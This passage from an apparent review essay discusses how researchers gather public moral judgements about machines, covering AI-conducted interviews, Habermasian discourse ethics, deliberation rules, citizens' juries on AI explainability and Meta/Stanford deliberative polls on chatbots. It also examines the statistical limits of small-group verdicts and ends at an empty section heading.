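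Researchers can also record people's reasoning as it happens. In *Human Driver's Reasoning on Moral Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Lee, Kang and Lee had 33 people in Korea think aloud as they worked through dilemmas based on real crash data. Some reasoned mainly about their own safety and that of their passengers, and others about fault or the number of casualties. In a third kind of reasoning, decisions varied with the situation and guilt played a large part. Thinking aloud leaves people less time to invent an explanation, but they can only voice the thoughts they are aware of.

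The participants who changed their minds when asked for reasons in the kidney interviews are some evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that people give reasons only to defend judgements they have already made. Alternatively, these participants may have had no firm view at first and settled on one under questioning. In that case, their reasons did shape their views, but the researchers recorded preferences that the interviews had helped to create.

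### Interviews conducted by AI

Since late 2025, AI systems that conduct interviews have begun to ease the usual limit on how many people a study can include. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the AI model Claude, tested its Anthropic Interviewer tool on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. The tool drafted an interview plan, which human researchers reviewed. It then interviewed each person in writing for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its questions to the answers. A researcher then analysed the transcripts with the tool's help, while another AI system grouped them into themes and counted how often each came up.

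The company then invited every Claude.ai user to take part during one week in December 2025. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries did so, in 70 languages. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls the claim plausible and cites the USC Shoah Foundation's archive, with roughly 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies about genocide, as the earlier benchmark.

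The participants talked about their hopes and fears for AI rather than choosing between victims or patients, so the results bear only indirectly on how machines should act. The most relevant concern is human autonomy, which includes AI making decisions without oversight. Claude identified this concern in 21.9% of the interviews, slightly less often than unreliability (26.7%) and jobs and the economy (22.3%).

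Follow-up questions revealed more about what people wanted, even at this scale. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, and when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about time with their families. A questionnaire would probably have recorded only the first answer.

A large sample helps most with rare views. In a random sample of 80,508 people, a view held by one person in 10,000 would almost certainly appear, while a random sample of 20 would have a 0.2% chance of including it. But the participants were Claude users who accepted an invitation to talk to Claude, and people who object to AI on principle are unlikely to be among them. The sample could be ten times larger without including many more of them. In separate research, Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Some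 of the other 85% may be reluctant to explain their views to an AI company's product. Their absence matters in practice because, according to Anthropic, the findings help shape how it builds Claude.

Finding a rare view also requires someone to notice it in the transcripts. No team can read 80,000 interviews closely, so Claude sorted them, assigning what each person most wanted from AI to one main category. An unusual answer can be lost in the nearest category, much as the coin-tossing expert's was, but here few humans would ever see the original. In the first study, Anthropic also wrote its hypotheses about each group of professionals into the tool's instructions, and the same tool asked the questions and helped to interpret the answers. If Claude has a blind spot, it may affect both stages. Human interviewers have blind spots too, but 20 of them are unlikely to share all the same ones.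 Anthropic has published the transcripts of the first 1,250 interviews, so outsiders can at least look for what the tool missed.

Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation* raises the question of what else might be lost when researchers use AI interviewers. One loss may be time with each participant, since the German interviews lasted 70 minutes on average, several times as long as those in Anthropic's first test. Another may be rapport. Berner-Rodoreda and colleagues found that rapport mattered even more when the interviewer argued back, because people have to feel comfortable before they will openly disagree. But some people may find it easier to admit an unpopular opinion to a machine. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a human or an AI interviewer and giving both groups the same moral dilemmas.

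More interviews also do not make self-reports more accurate. In the first study, 65% of participants said AI's main role in their work was collaborating with them, and 35% said it was doing tasks for them. When Anthropic analysed actual conversations with Claude, the split was nearly even, with collaboration in 47% of tasks and Claude doing the task in 49%. The company notes that the two groups of people may have differed, and that users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends. But people may also describe themselves as more in charge than they are, in which case another 80,000 interviews would produce the same error.

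## How group deliberation is supposed to produce agreement

An interviewee who gives a weak reason may never hear a good objection to it, because interviewers usually don't argue. In group deliberation, people give reasons, hear each other's and may revise their judgement. The best-known argument that this can settle moral questions is discourse ethics, the theory of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in rational discourse.

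Habermas starts from Kant, who thought a person could test a moral rule alone by considering whether everyone could want it as a general rule. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, objects that this works only if people's lives are similar enough for each person to imagine how the rule looks to all the others. In a society with many religions and ways of life, people have to learn this from one another.

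### One rule for a delivery robot

The 100 adults in the example town disagree about what a delivery robot should do when it passes someone who has fallen. Suppose the council proposes that the robot must stop, film the scene and call for help.

Under Habermas's discourse principle (D), a norm can claim validity only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discourse. A practical discourse is a discussion about what people ought to do in which only reasons count. The people concerned by the council's rule include those who fall, passers-by who are filmed, customers waiting for medicine and the ambulance staff who take the calls. The council could not establish that the rule is valid just by showing that 70 residents like it.

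(D) leaves open how anyone would justify a norm, so Habermas adds the universalisation principle, or (U). To apply it, people consider what would foreseeably happen if everyone followed the norm, side effects included, and how that would affect each person's interests and values. The norm is valid if everyone could jointly accept those effects without coercion.

Under the robot rule, some medicine would arrive late, some ambulances would go out to people who had only sat down, and the delivery company would have films of people lying helpless in the street. A resident who finds such films degrading has a relevant objection even if nobody ever misuses them, because values count as well as interests. A customer who rejects the rule needs a reason that still seems good from the position of the person lying in the street, so a ten-minute wait isn't enough by itself.

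The discussion itself has to meet four conditions. Everyone who could make a relevant contribution may take part, all have an equal chance to speak, they mean what they say, and no external or internal coercion affects their answers. In earlier work, Habermas called a discussion that fully met such conditions the ideal speech situation. A town meeting about the robots would fall short if it were held while shift workers were on duty, if the company's engineer did most of the talking, if the company hid a plan to sell the films, or if residents who worked for the company feared for their jobs.

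Habermas argues that anyone who seriously tries to convince other people already presupposes these conditions. A councillor who gets their way by keeping the shift workers away, for example, has not convinced the town. If the conditions hold, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests and values can decide the outcome, which is how Habermas derives (U) from the rules of arguing. Critics call the derivation circular because he assumes fairness at the start. He replies that the conditions are duties people have while they argue, not moral duties that apply everywhere, but he admits that he has only sketched the derivation.

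Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, explains that speakers in such a discussion make three kinds of claim. A resident might claim that the robot can tell a fall from someone tying a shoelace (truth), that robots should not film people who can't consent (rightness), or that she would want the robot to stop for her own father (sincerity). Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, note that listeners can reject a statement as strategic if it fails on any of the three. Monti argues that chatbots cannot properly make such claims, because they have no experience of the world, no place in a society of equals and no inner states to be sincere about. A chatbot might still summarise the residents' arguments, but on this view its "yes" would not count towards agreement.

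### Everyone affected and twelve people in a room

(D) concerns what everyone affected could accept under ideal conditions, whereas a study shows what a few people accepted one afternoon. Suppose twelve of the town's adults, drawn by lot, all agree that the robot should film. Like the eight interviews, the draw could easily have missed all five residents who object to filming. It also leaves out visitors, children and people who will move to the town later. Some of those most likely to fall, such as people with advanced dementia, could not take part even if drawn.

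Habermas regards even a well-conducted agreement as fallible, since someone may later raise an objection that nobody had considered. What a group agrees on is therefore evidence about what everyone could agree on, and how good the evidence is depends on who was missing and how the discussion went. (Critics also dispute whether even ideal agreement would make a rule right.)

A valid general norm doesn't decide every case. Habermas accepts that people must also discuss whether it fits the situation, for example when a robot passes a fallen man while carrying a defibrillator to someone else. This need makes it difficult to program the robot beforehand, and the German ethics commission had the same worry about car crashes.

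People also don't always act on what they have agreed. Habermas concedes that consensus does not lead directly to action, because people who see that a reason is good still have other motives. The Americans who approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers, but were reluctant to buy one, are probably an example of this.

### Turning the theory into a meeting

James Fishkin, an American political scientist, lists five conditions for good deliberation in *When the People Speak* (2009). In good deliberation, participants have accurate and relevant information. Each side answers the other's arguments, which he calls substantive balance. The participants include people who hold the main positions found among the public. They weigh the arguments sincerely, and they judge each argument on its merits, whoever makes it. All five conditions are matters of degree, so a researcher can try to measure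 how far a discussion met each of them.

*Ethical autonomous vehicles* (Saarinen, 2024), a master's thesis from the University of Turku in Finland, turns discourse ethics into a procedure for five people to discuss car crashes. The facilitator gives everyone the same written scenarios, and participants can ask about anything unclear. Each participant in turn gives an answer and the reasons for it. They continue until one answer has three of the five votes, then examine the reasons for it together. The facilitator may step in to keep the discussion civil or on topic but takes no side, and ends each scenario by summing up what the group said and decided.

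Taking turns gives quiet people a chance to speak, and shared materials prevent anyone from winning an argument because only they know the facts. But shared materials can still be one-sided. If a briefing describes only the lives that robots would save by filming, everyone starts with the same slanted information. In Fishkin's own projects, organisers ask advocates of rival positions to check the briefing.

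Participants in Saarinen's group also had to follow five rules, which Koskinen, Knaapi-Junnila and colleagues, in *Ethical governance model for the data economy ecosystems*, call house rules:

1. Help to create a safe and respectful atmosphere, and aim for the common good, not for victory.
2. Speak clearly and avoid jargon, since the purpose is to learn together.
3. Be concise, consider how your contribution helps the group towards its goal, and listen to people who disagree with you.
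4. Give reasons for your position, especially if you feel strongly about it, and stay open to other views.
5. Be sincere, and have no hidden aims.

The rules came out of Finnish workshops in which citizens, companies, municipalities and voluntary organisations designed a system for managing consent to the use of personal data. Koskinen and colleagues report that every participant could accept the resulting proposal. The researchers want to keep out "strategic games", in which people try to get their way through bargaining, hidden agendas or authority instead of better arguments.

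None of the five rules covers who gets an invitation, so the organisers decide who is included. The third rule, on conciseness, could also discourage late objections. Koskinen and colleagues link conciseness to keeping to the schedule as a sign of respect, so a participant who thinks of an awkward objection ten minutes before the end may feel it would be rude to raise it.

Organisers also have to decide how the discussion ends. If everyone must agree, one person can block a new rule, and the robots keep whatever setting the company gave them. The last objector is also likely to face a lot of pressure. If a majority is enough, the group can stop before it has answered the minority's objections. Saarinen, following the information systems researchers Ross and Chiasson, accepts a majority decision only if the group would give it up as soon as someone found a better solution. This condition is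 sensible, but a group that meets once has no chance to reopen the question. Fishkin's deliberative polls avoid the problem because participants make no joint decision. They fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after the discussion, so nobody has to agree in public.

### Why people end up agreeing

Suppose one of the residents who object to filming joins the group, and by the end of the evening she supports the council's rule. Someone may have persuaded her that an injured man's need for help outweighs her wish not to be filmed. She may have learned that the robot deletes its films within an hour, which changes her beliefs about the rule but not her values. She may have compromised by dropping her objection in return for a ban on filming near the school. She may have conformed because she didn't want to be the only one against, or agreed because it was late and she was tired.

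A participant might vote for a rule because she was persuaded, learned something new, compromised, conformed or got tired. Only persuasion and new information produce what Habermas means by agreement. He distinguishes agreement from a contract, which each person accepts from their own self-interested point of view, and a compromise is a contract in this sense. His standard is demanding, since compromise is often the best that people can manage in politics. Conformity and tiredness have nothing to do with the merits of the rule. The minutes of the meeting would record the same vote in all five cases. Researchers could ask her again in private after the group has decided, which could at least expose agreement that lasted only as long as the meeting. Experiments on conformity suggest that this is worth checking.

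People who sincerely support the same rule may have different reasons for it. One resident wants the robot to stop because the fallen man might die, and another because it is callous to pass by. They will disagree as soon as the man says he is fine and waves the robot away. The philosopher John Rawls thought that agreement from different moral starting points, which he called an overlapping consensus, could support the basic institutions of a society. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, are less confident. They cite Jeremy Waldron's example of religious toleration, which Christians, Kantians and followers of John Stuart Mill can all support on their own grounds. Waldron thinks these grounds lead to different kinds of toleration, and that the differences emerge in the very disputes people need the principle to settle. Programmers face the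 same difficulty because they have to settle cases the group never discussed.

Residents may also accept a rule without believing in it, perhaps because they expect to lose a fight over it. Rawls called such an arrangement a modus vivendi and expected it to break down when the balance of power shifted. After a majority decision, the losing side may not accept the rule, even if it accepts that the vote was fair.

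### Agreeing about what is at stake

Dryzek and Niemeyer think that deliberation should aim for meta-consensus, which is weaker than agreement on a single answer. In their model, a person's preference about a policy depends on values and on beliefs about what the policy will do. A group can therefore agree on values, beliefs or the preferred policy, and each kind of agreement has a corresponding form of meta-consensus. Members reach normative meta-consensus when they recognise one another's values as legitimate, even if they rank them differently. They reach epistemic meta-consensus when they accept one another's beliefs as credible and relevant, even if they do not share them. They reach preference meta-consensus when they agree on which options are acceptable, or on how the options relate to one another.

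*The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) illustrates this with a citizens' jury, in which a few members of the public hear evidence, deliberate and make a recommendation. In 2000, twelve people spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through protected rainforest in north-eastern Australia. The researchers identified four positions.

| Position | Main value | Does the road help the community? | Does it damage the environment? | Preference |
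|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatist | Community | No | No | Leave the road as it is |
| Preservationist | Environment | No | Yes | Close it |
| Optimist | Community | Yes | No | Upgrade it |
| Propitiatist | Environment | Yes | Yes | Upgrade it |

All four groups recognised both the community's needs and the environment as legitimate concerns, which is a normative meta-consensus. By the end, the jurors also agreed that the real choice was between closing the road and all the other options. Niemeyer and Dryzek also expect good deliberation to align reasons with preferences, so that people who want the same policy agree on the relevant reasons. By that standard, the Optimists' and Propitiatists' shared support for an upgrade is weaker than it looks.

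Preference meta-consensus can also make a majority decision less arbitrary. Suppose three residents vote on pairs of options for the robot. Anna prefers that it stop, then that it call for help and drive on, then that it ignore the person. Ben prefers calling, then ignoring, then stopping. Carl prefers ignoring, then stopping, then calling. Stopping beats calling, calling beats ignoring, and ignoring beats stopping, each by two votes to one, so the winner depends on the order of the votes.

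If the three come to agree that the question is how much help a robot should give, the options form a line from most help to least. Carl, who wants the least help, should then prefer a quick call to a full stop. Once he swaps his last two options, calling beats both of the others, so the vote has a clear winner even though the three residents still have different favourites. Social choice theorists call such rankings single-peaked, because each person's approval falls steadily on either side of a favourite. But Carl may have had a good reason for his original ranking. He might think that a robot that calls and leaves discourages passers-by from helping. In that case, the vote has a clear winner only because he set aside a relevant objection.

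I would be more cautious about the epistemic version.

Niemeyer and Dryzek suggest that a group should treat citizens' accounts of how pollution harmed their health as equally valid as epidemiological evidence, even when the two conflict. But if residents say that the robots keep hitting people and the accident records show no collisions, the group needs to find out which account is correct. Agreeing on a list of acceptable options can also exclude people. The truck drivers who questioned whether self-driving trucks should be introduced at all would have no place in a group that had agreed to discuss only crash rules. Dryzek and Niemeyer recognise the general danger and want critical scrutiny of both the content of a meta-consensus and how the group reached it.

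### Skilled speakers and hidden dissent

The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that debate aimed at winning suits well-educated, well-off men and sidelines other ways of making a point, such as telling a personal story. She also distrusted appeals to the common good, because people easily mistake the interests of the powerful for it, and everyone else then has to set their own concerns aside. If a wheelchair user tells the meeting how a stationary robot trapped her on a narrow pavement, the first house rule may lead others to think she is pleading for herself when she should be thinking of the town.

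Deliberative theorists have a fairly good answer to this. (U) covers each person's particular interests and values, so Habermas has no grounds for excluding her concern. In *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* (2000), Dryzek accepts storytelling and rhetoric as long as they don't coerce anyone and they connect a particular experience to a more general point. Her story makes that connection, since the same thing could happen to any wheelchair user. In *Are you talking to me?*, Knaapi-Junnila, Rantanen and Koskinen (2022) combine Habermas's rational discourse with "invitational rhetoric", an attitude of respectful listening, to help laypeople take part. Koskinen and colleagues also propose that boards governing the use of personal data include a "guardian of interest", someone with the knowledge and authority to offset the power of companies.

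Lynn Sanders's objection in *Against Deliberation* (1997) is harder to answer. She argued that some people are better at arguing in the calm, reasoned way that deliberation rewards, and that listeners take some people less seriously whatever they say. Giving everyone equal turns doesn't change how people listen. Fishkin's condition that participants judge arguments on their merits addresses the problem in principle, but a facilitator can't enforce it. Researchers can at least check whether groups drift towards the opinions that their richer or better-educated members held at the start. Sanders preferred testimony, in which people state their own perspective without having to look for common ground, much as they do in an interview.

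Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, thinks conflict is a permanent part of politics. She calls the pursuit of universal rational consensus "the real threat to democracy" because appeals to rationality can hide violence. Other critics point to the radical groups of the 1970s that made decisions by consensus, in which the ban on dissent concealed informal oppression.

*Deliberación, pluralism y consenso* counters that people with plural views can reach consensus, and cites deliberations in Switzerland, Australia, Canada and elsewhere as evidence. That answers the claim that agreement is impossible, but not the worry about what happens to dissenters when a group agrees. Dryzek and Niemeyer have a better reply, which is that Mouffe also needs a shared standard for which positions deserve respect, because she rejects differences that involve subordination and wants opponents to treat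 one another as respected adversaries. Such a standard makes meta-consensus possible. For example, the residents could agree that rescue and privacy both matter while still disagreeing about cameras.

Mouffe could answer that whoever has the most power will shape the shared standard too. Organisers can reduce that risk by letting members publish their objections next to the group's decision, as judges in many courts do. Anyone who read the decision on the robots would also see the case against filming.

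## What public groups have decided about machines

Researchers who bring members of the public together to discuss machines often don't ask them for a joint decision. Some record the conversation and poll participants at the end, others hold citizens' juries or deliberative polls, and a few tell their groups to reach consensus. How much we can learn from the results depends on the method and on who took part.

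### Ninety minutes on farm robots

For *You're opening Pandora's Box* (2025), Sassano, Sparrow and colleagues held 12 "dialogue groups" on AI and robots in Australian farming. A recruitment firm found the 67 participants. Half of the groups came from big cities and half from farming regions. Groups of four to seven met on Zoom for 90 minutes, and each participant received a $100 voucher. The researchers described fruit and poultry farms that ran without farmers, then added complications such as a disease threat or operators who made the decisions from overseas.

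Participants discussed each kind of farm and then answered poll questions, without being asked to reach agreement as a group. 68% thought that protection against disease justified fully automated poultry farming, while 12% disagreed. Asked whether animal welfare justified it, 33% agreed, 35% were neutral and 32% disagreed.

People on both sides of the welfare question cared about the birds. Some expected robots to treat chickens more consistently than human workers, a few of whom are cruel. Others expected automation to end free-range farming. In Dryzek and Niemeyer's terms, these people had a normative meta-consensus but disagreed about what the robots would do. Evidence from a working automated farm would probably help them more than another discussion of values.

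Sassano and colleagues conclude that the discussions neither reduced participants' scepticism nor produced consensus. The lack of consensus is weak evidence that agreement is impossible, since nobody was trying to reach it. Participants voted only at the end, so it is also hard to tell whether anyone's opinion changed. Many participants thought that companies would automate farming whatever the public wanted, so some of those who called it justified may merely have been resigned to it.

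The researchers recorded dissent mainly through quotations, each with a group number. One member of Group 5 would welcome robots that doubled a wheat harvest but not robots that only cut the wage bill. The quotation shows that this objection came up, but not whether the rest of the group accepted it.

Two Canadian studies also collected opinions without asking for a verdict. In one, *Assessment of a multimedia-based prospective method to support public deliberations* (Lehoux, Jimenez-Pernett and colleagues, 2016), 38 people in Montreal watched short films about three fictional technologies, including a home robot that learns from its owner. In each of four three-and-a-half-hour workshops, participants took turns naming two or three features they liked and two or three they disliked, and only then discussed how to improve the design. This order brings out some objections before the group has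 settled on a view, although the last person to speak has already heard everyone else.

Darcel, Upshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in Canadian primary care*, held twelve 90-minute video sessions in 2020 with 22 patients, 21 primary care professionals and five health system leaders. They recruited through online advertisements and one researcher's professional contacts, and sent everyone an information pack beforehand. When discussing whether an algorithm should be explainable, all but one of the patients said they would trust it because they trusted the doctor or nurse using it. The researchers had designed the series so that patients and professionals could talk to each other, and patients may have found it awkward to say anything else in front of a doctor.

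### Students who had to agree

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Productive Discussion Moves in Groups Addressing Controversial Issues*, told their groups to reach a consensus. They paid 51 Korean undergraduates about $36 each and randomly divided them into 17 groups of three. In just under an hour, each group worked through five dilemmas, most of them about humanlike household robots. In one, a robot needs to collect private data around the clock for an upgrade, and the group decides whether its owner should allow this. In another, parents rely more and more on robots to interact with their children, and the group considers whether the state should set age limits.

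Kim and colleagues studied how well the groups argued rather than what they decided. They scored 83 recorded discussions for integrative complexity, the extent to which a group considers different viewpoints and combines them. Scores were higher when students drew on their feelings and experiences or admitted that a dilemma was hard, and lower when students often summarised or extended one another's ideas. The researchers suspect that much of this apparent cooperation was polite repetition, which let groups agree without facing the difficult part of the dilemma.

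The finding about feelings and experience is the firmest. The other two only just reach statistical significance, and the researchers tested 14 kinds of remark at once, so one of them could easily be due to chance. If the finding about summarising is right, it counts against treating smooth agreement as a sign of good deliberation. Some students also spoke in a role, such as representative of an environmental group, so their agreement may not have reflected their own views.

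### The luck of the draw

Groups of three are small enough to agree by chance. If 60% of a population favours a rule and 40% opposes it, three people drawn at random would all favour it 22% of the time (0.6³) and all oppose it 6% of the time (0.4³). About 28% of such groups would therefore be unanimous before anyone spoke, and a researcher who looked only at the final agreement would wrongly credit it to the discussion.

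Luck affects majority decisions too. A random group of five has a majority for the rule if three, four or five of its members favour it. The chances of these are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to about 68%. Nearly a third of such groups would start with a majority against a rule that most people support. The table gives the same calculation for other group sizes, and the chance that two separate groups would start with opposite majorities.

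| Group size | Majority for the rule | Two groups have opposite majorities | Everyone already agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 46% | 28% |
| 5 | 68% | 43% | 9% |
| 15 | 79% | 34% | 0.05% |
| 25 | 85% | 26% | less than 0.001% |

If a group of 15 from this population is unanimous after discussion, the discussion almost certainly changed some people's votes, for good reasons or bad ones. But chance alone could explain two groups of 15 reaching opposite majority decisions, which would happen a third of the time without any discussion.

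Luck matters much less when the public leans heavily one way. If 80% of people favour the rule, a random group of 15 has a majority for it 99.6% of the time. One group's vote is therefore a fair guide to which side most people are on when opinion is lopsided, and a poor one when it is close. (This assumes a random draw, and most groups consist of people who volunteered.)

### Two juries on AI that can't explain itself

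The best way to check how much a verdict depends on the group is to ask a second group the same question. In February 2019, two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the systems less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers advertised mainly on a job website and received 451 applications. They chose jurors to resemble the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and attitude to automated decisions, and paid them £500 each plus expenses.

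Both juries saw the same materials and presentations, could question all the witnesses and had the same two facilitators. Three independent experts checked the materials for bias. Jurors then considered three imaginary AI systems in each of four settings. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, showing which facts it used but not how it used them. System C was more accurate than an expert and explained nothing. After discussing the systems in small groups, jurors voted anonymously by electronic ballot and could type in up to three reasons. The table shows both juries' combined votes.

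| Setting | A: full explanation, least accurate | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors didn't have to agree, and they never fully did, though they came close on kidneys. Their reasons help explain why their views differed between settings. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, whereas many jurors thought a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly. They also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice. One comment from a Coventry group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know what order the balls came out in. The comparison works for a patient who gets the kidney, but a patient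 whom the system has passed over for years might well want to know why.

System A came first in the criminal justice vote but without a majority. If the jurors' rankings were single-peaked along the line from most explanation to most accuracy, the eight who chose C would prefer B to A, and B would beat A head-to-head by 21 votes to 15. The winner would then depend partly on the voting rule.

McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the jurors were more ambivalent than their preference for accuracy suggests. Answers to another ballot question support this. In the kidney case, 13 of the 36 jurors thought it very or fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, yet 33 voted for the system that gives none, so at least ten must have done both. They probably wanted an explanation but were not willing to lose accuracy for it. Van der Veer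 and colleagues note that a simpler system is sometimes just as accurate. A hospital that looked only at the 33 votes might conclude that it need not offer explanations even in those cases.

The two juries voted similarly on three of the four settings, but on recruitment the Manchester jurors split evenly, with six votes for each system, while the combined totals imply that the Coventry jurors gave A one vote, B 14 and C three. A regulator who had commissioned only one jury would have reported either a clear public preference for B or an even three-way split, depending on the city.

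Randomly splitting the 36 recruitment votes into two groups of 18 would produce a gap this large in support for B less than 2% of the time. With four settings, though, the chance of at least one such gap could be as high as 7%. So there is some evidence, though not conclusive, that something other than chance caused the difference. It could have been the jurors' starting opinions, differences between the cities, or an argument that caught on in Coventry and never came up in Manchester. The reported votes were taken after the discussion, so they don't show which explanation is right.

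Repeating a jury can't reveal a bias that both juries share. In the health settings, jurors heard from people close to the patients, including someone waiting for a kidney. In the other two settings, they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruitment agency staff, but not from rejected applicants or defendants. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the comparison. The organisers also set the accuracy levels for both juries to make the choice clear rather than to match real systems. A third jury would be a more useful test with different witnesses than with the same programme.

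### Four countries discuss chatbots

Deliberative polls can involve far more people than juries. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one that Meta, which makes chatbots, ran with James Fishkin's lab at Stanford over a weekend in October 2023. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and each country's participants deliberated separately in their own language.

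The participants received briefing materials on 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, with arguments for and against each. They discussed the proposals by video in small groups and asked experts questions in larger sessions. Software chaired the small groups, managing the speaking queue, prompting people who hadn't spoken and intervening when someone was rude. The table shows, for some of the proposals, the share of participants in favour before and after the weekend.

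| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Be as humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 53% → 63% | 53% → 58% | 46% → 62% | 47% → 52% |
| Offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73% → 78% | 78% → 78% | 70% → 77% | 68% → 73% |

Support for secretly using people's conversations fell in all four countries, so the change is hard to attribute to one persuasive speaker. Other results varied by country. On the simple question of whether chatbots should be humanlike, support among participants rose from 38% to 54% in Spain after the discussions but fell from 42% to 40% in Germany. As with the recruitment votes in Manchester and Coventry, these figures aren't enough to tell whether the countries differ or the discussions just happened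 to go differently.

Some increases in support may have come largely from discussion helping undecided people form a preference, without converting many opponents. In Germany, the share who thought informed users should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romance, rose from 26% to 37%. "Don't know" answers fell from 13% to 5%, while the share opposed stayed at about 50%. However, equal numbers of people could also have changed sides in each direction.

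People's opinions of chatbots could have changed that autumn without any discussion, so a control group of 1,108 people filled in both questionnaires but did not deliberate. The researchers estimated the effect of taking part by subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change. In Brazil, participants' average rating for the secret use of conversations fell from 5.08 to 4.02 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the control group's rose by about 0.09. The estimated effect was therefore −1.15, the largest for any proposal in Brazil. Deliberation had a statistically significant effect on seven proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany and 11 in Spain. With about three dozen proposals in each country, chance alone would produce about two significant effects per country.

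The control group makes these results more convincing than the farm groups' single poll, but the comparison is imperfect. Of the people invited to deliberate, 39% took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second questionnaire. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually interested or open-minded. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education and call them generalisable to each country's population, but these weights can't correct for interest in the subject.

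In Germany, the participants and the control group differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the discussions. The largest German effect, 1.01 points, concerned whether chatbots should take their information mainly from organisations in the user's country. Participants started 0.7 points below the control group and finished about 0.3 above it, so most of the effect came from closing the initial gap. If that gap arose by chance, it would probably have shrunk anyway. The Brazilian result is stronger because the gap there grew, with participants starting 0.67 points below the control group and ending about 1.8 below.

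Participants also learned over the weekend, though perhaps less than the phrase "informed public" suggests. The share who knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it makes things up rose from 25% to 33% in Brazil, and by 16 to 21 percentage points in the other three countries.

The percentages show how many people disagreed with each proposal, but not why. Participants also had to respond to a fixed list of proposals. In the Australian groups, several participants asked whether farm robots existed mainly to raise profits. A forum run by a chatbot company to discuss proposals about chatbot design has no obvious place for such a question, though a participant could put it to the experts.

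Later forums have discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* brought together 503 people from India and the United States in November 2025, with companies including Microsoft and PayPal as partners. Participants supported using agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for complex medical and financial ones. They became more willing to let an agent act alone if the user kept control, for instance by giving final approval. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has announced another forum for 2026 with more companies.

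Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has also asked the public about the details of legislation. For its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated in October 2025 on the proposals in a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as jobs, health care and housing. The study compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people. A random sample of 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on an evenly divided question, so only a large difference between Colorado and the rest of the country would be distinguishable from sampling error.

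### Votes from people who have talked

Even that margin is too small if the 52 people influenced one another. Suppose 15 residents of the town with the delivery robots meet in three groups of five. One group includes a retired nurse, who explains that people who have had a stroke often can't call for help, and all five members vote for robots that stop. If she had stayed at home, several of those votes might have been different, whereas her absence from an ordinary survey would have changed only one answer.

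Statisticians measure this kind of resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if members of the same group are no more alike than members of different groups, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer. For groups of m people, dividing the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. When groups must reach consensus, ρ is 1 for their final answers. The 51 Korean students, in groups of three, therefore gave 17 joint answers to each dilemma, even if the members of each group sincerely agreed.

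Kim and colleagues allowed for a similar problem in their analysis, because each group of students held up to five of the recorded discussions. In their model, differences between the groups account for about 8% of the variation in quality that the types of remark don't explain. Even this small share means that the 83 discussions provide only about as much information as 62 independent ones.

Chang and colleagues tested the changes in the chatbot poll with t-tests, which treat each participant as a separate observation. Suppose that the 393 Americans met in groups of ten and that ρ was 0.05. They would then provide as much information as 393 / 1.45, or 271, independent people. A change reported at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 10% chance of arising by luck, so it would no longer be significant. A change reported at the 0.1% level, like the fall in support for secretly using conversations,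 would easily remain significant. The influence of the larger sessions is harder to correct for. If one expert in the Spanish sessions gave a particularly good answer about humanlike chatbots, she could have influenced people in every Spanish group at once, and finding out how much of the change was due to her would take another weekend with other experts.

Using more and smaller groups reduces the problem but brings fewer views into each discussion. If ρ is 0.05, 72 people in twelve groups of six give about as much information as 58 independent people, while the same 72 in four groups of 18 give about as much as 39. But a view held by 10% of the public would have nobody to argue for it in about 53% of random groups of six, compared with 15% of groups of 18.

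## Experiments that compare people's judgements alone and in groups

The published votes of the Australian farm groups and the two English juries all came after discussion, so they don't show how the discussion changed people's judgements. To measure such changes, psychologists ask people to judge a case alone, then decide it together, then judge it alone again. Most of these experiments are about killing, sex, abortion or money, so conclusions about machines are usually inferences from other moral questions.

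### Alone, together and alone again

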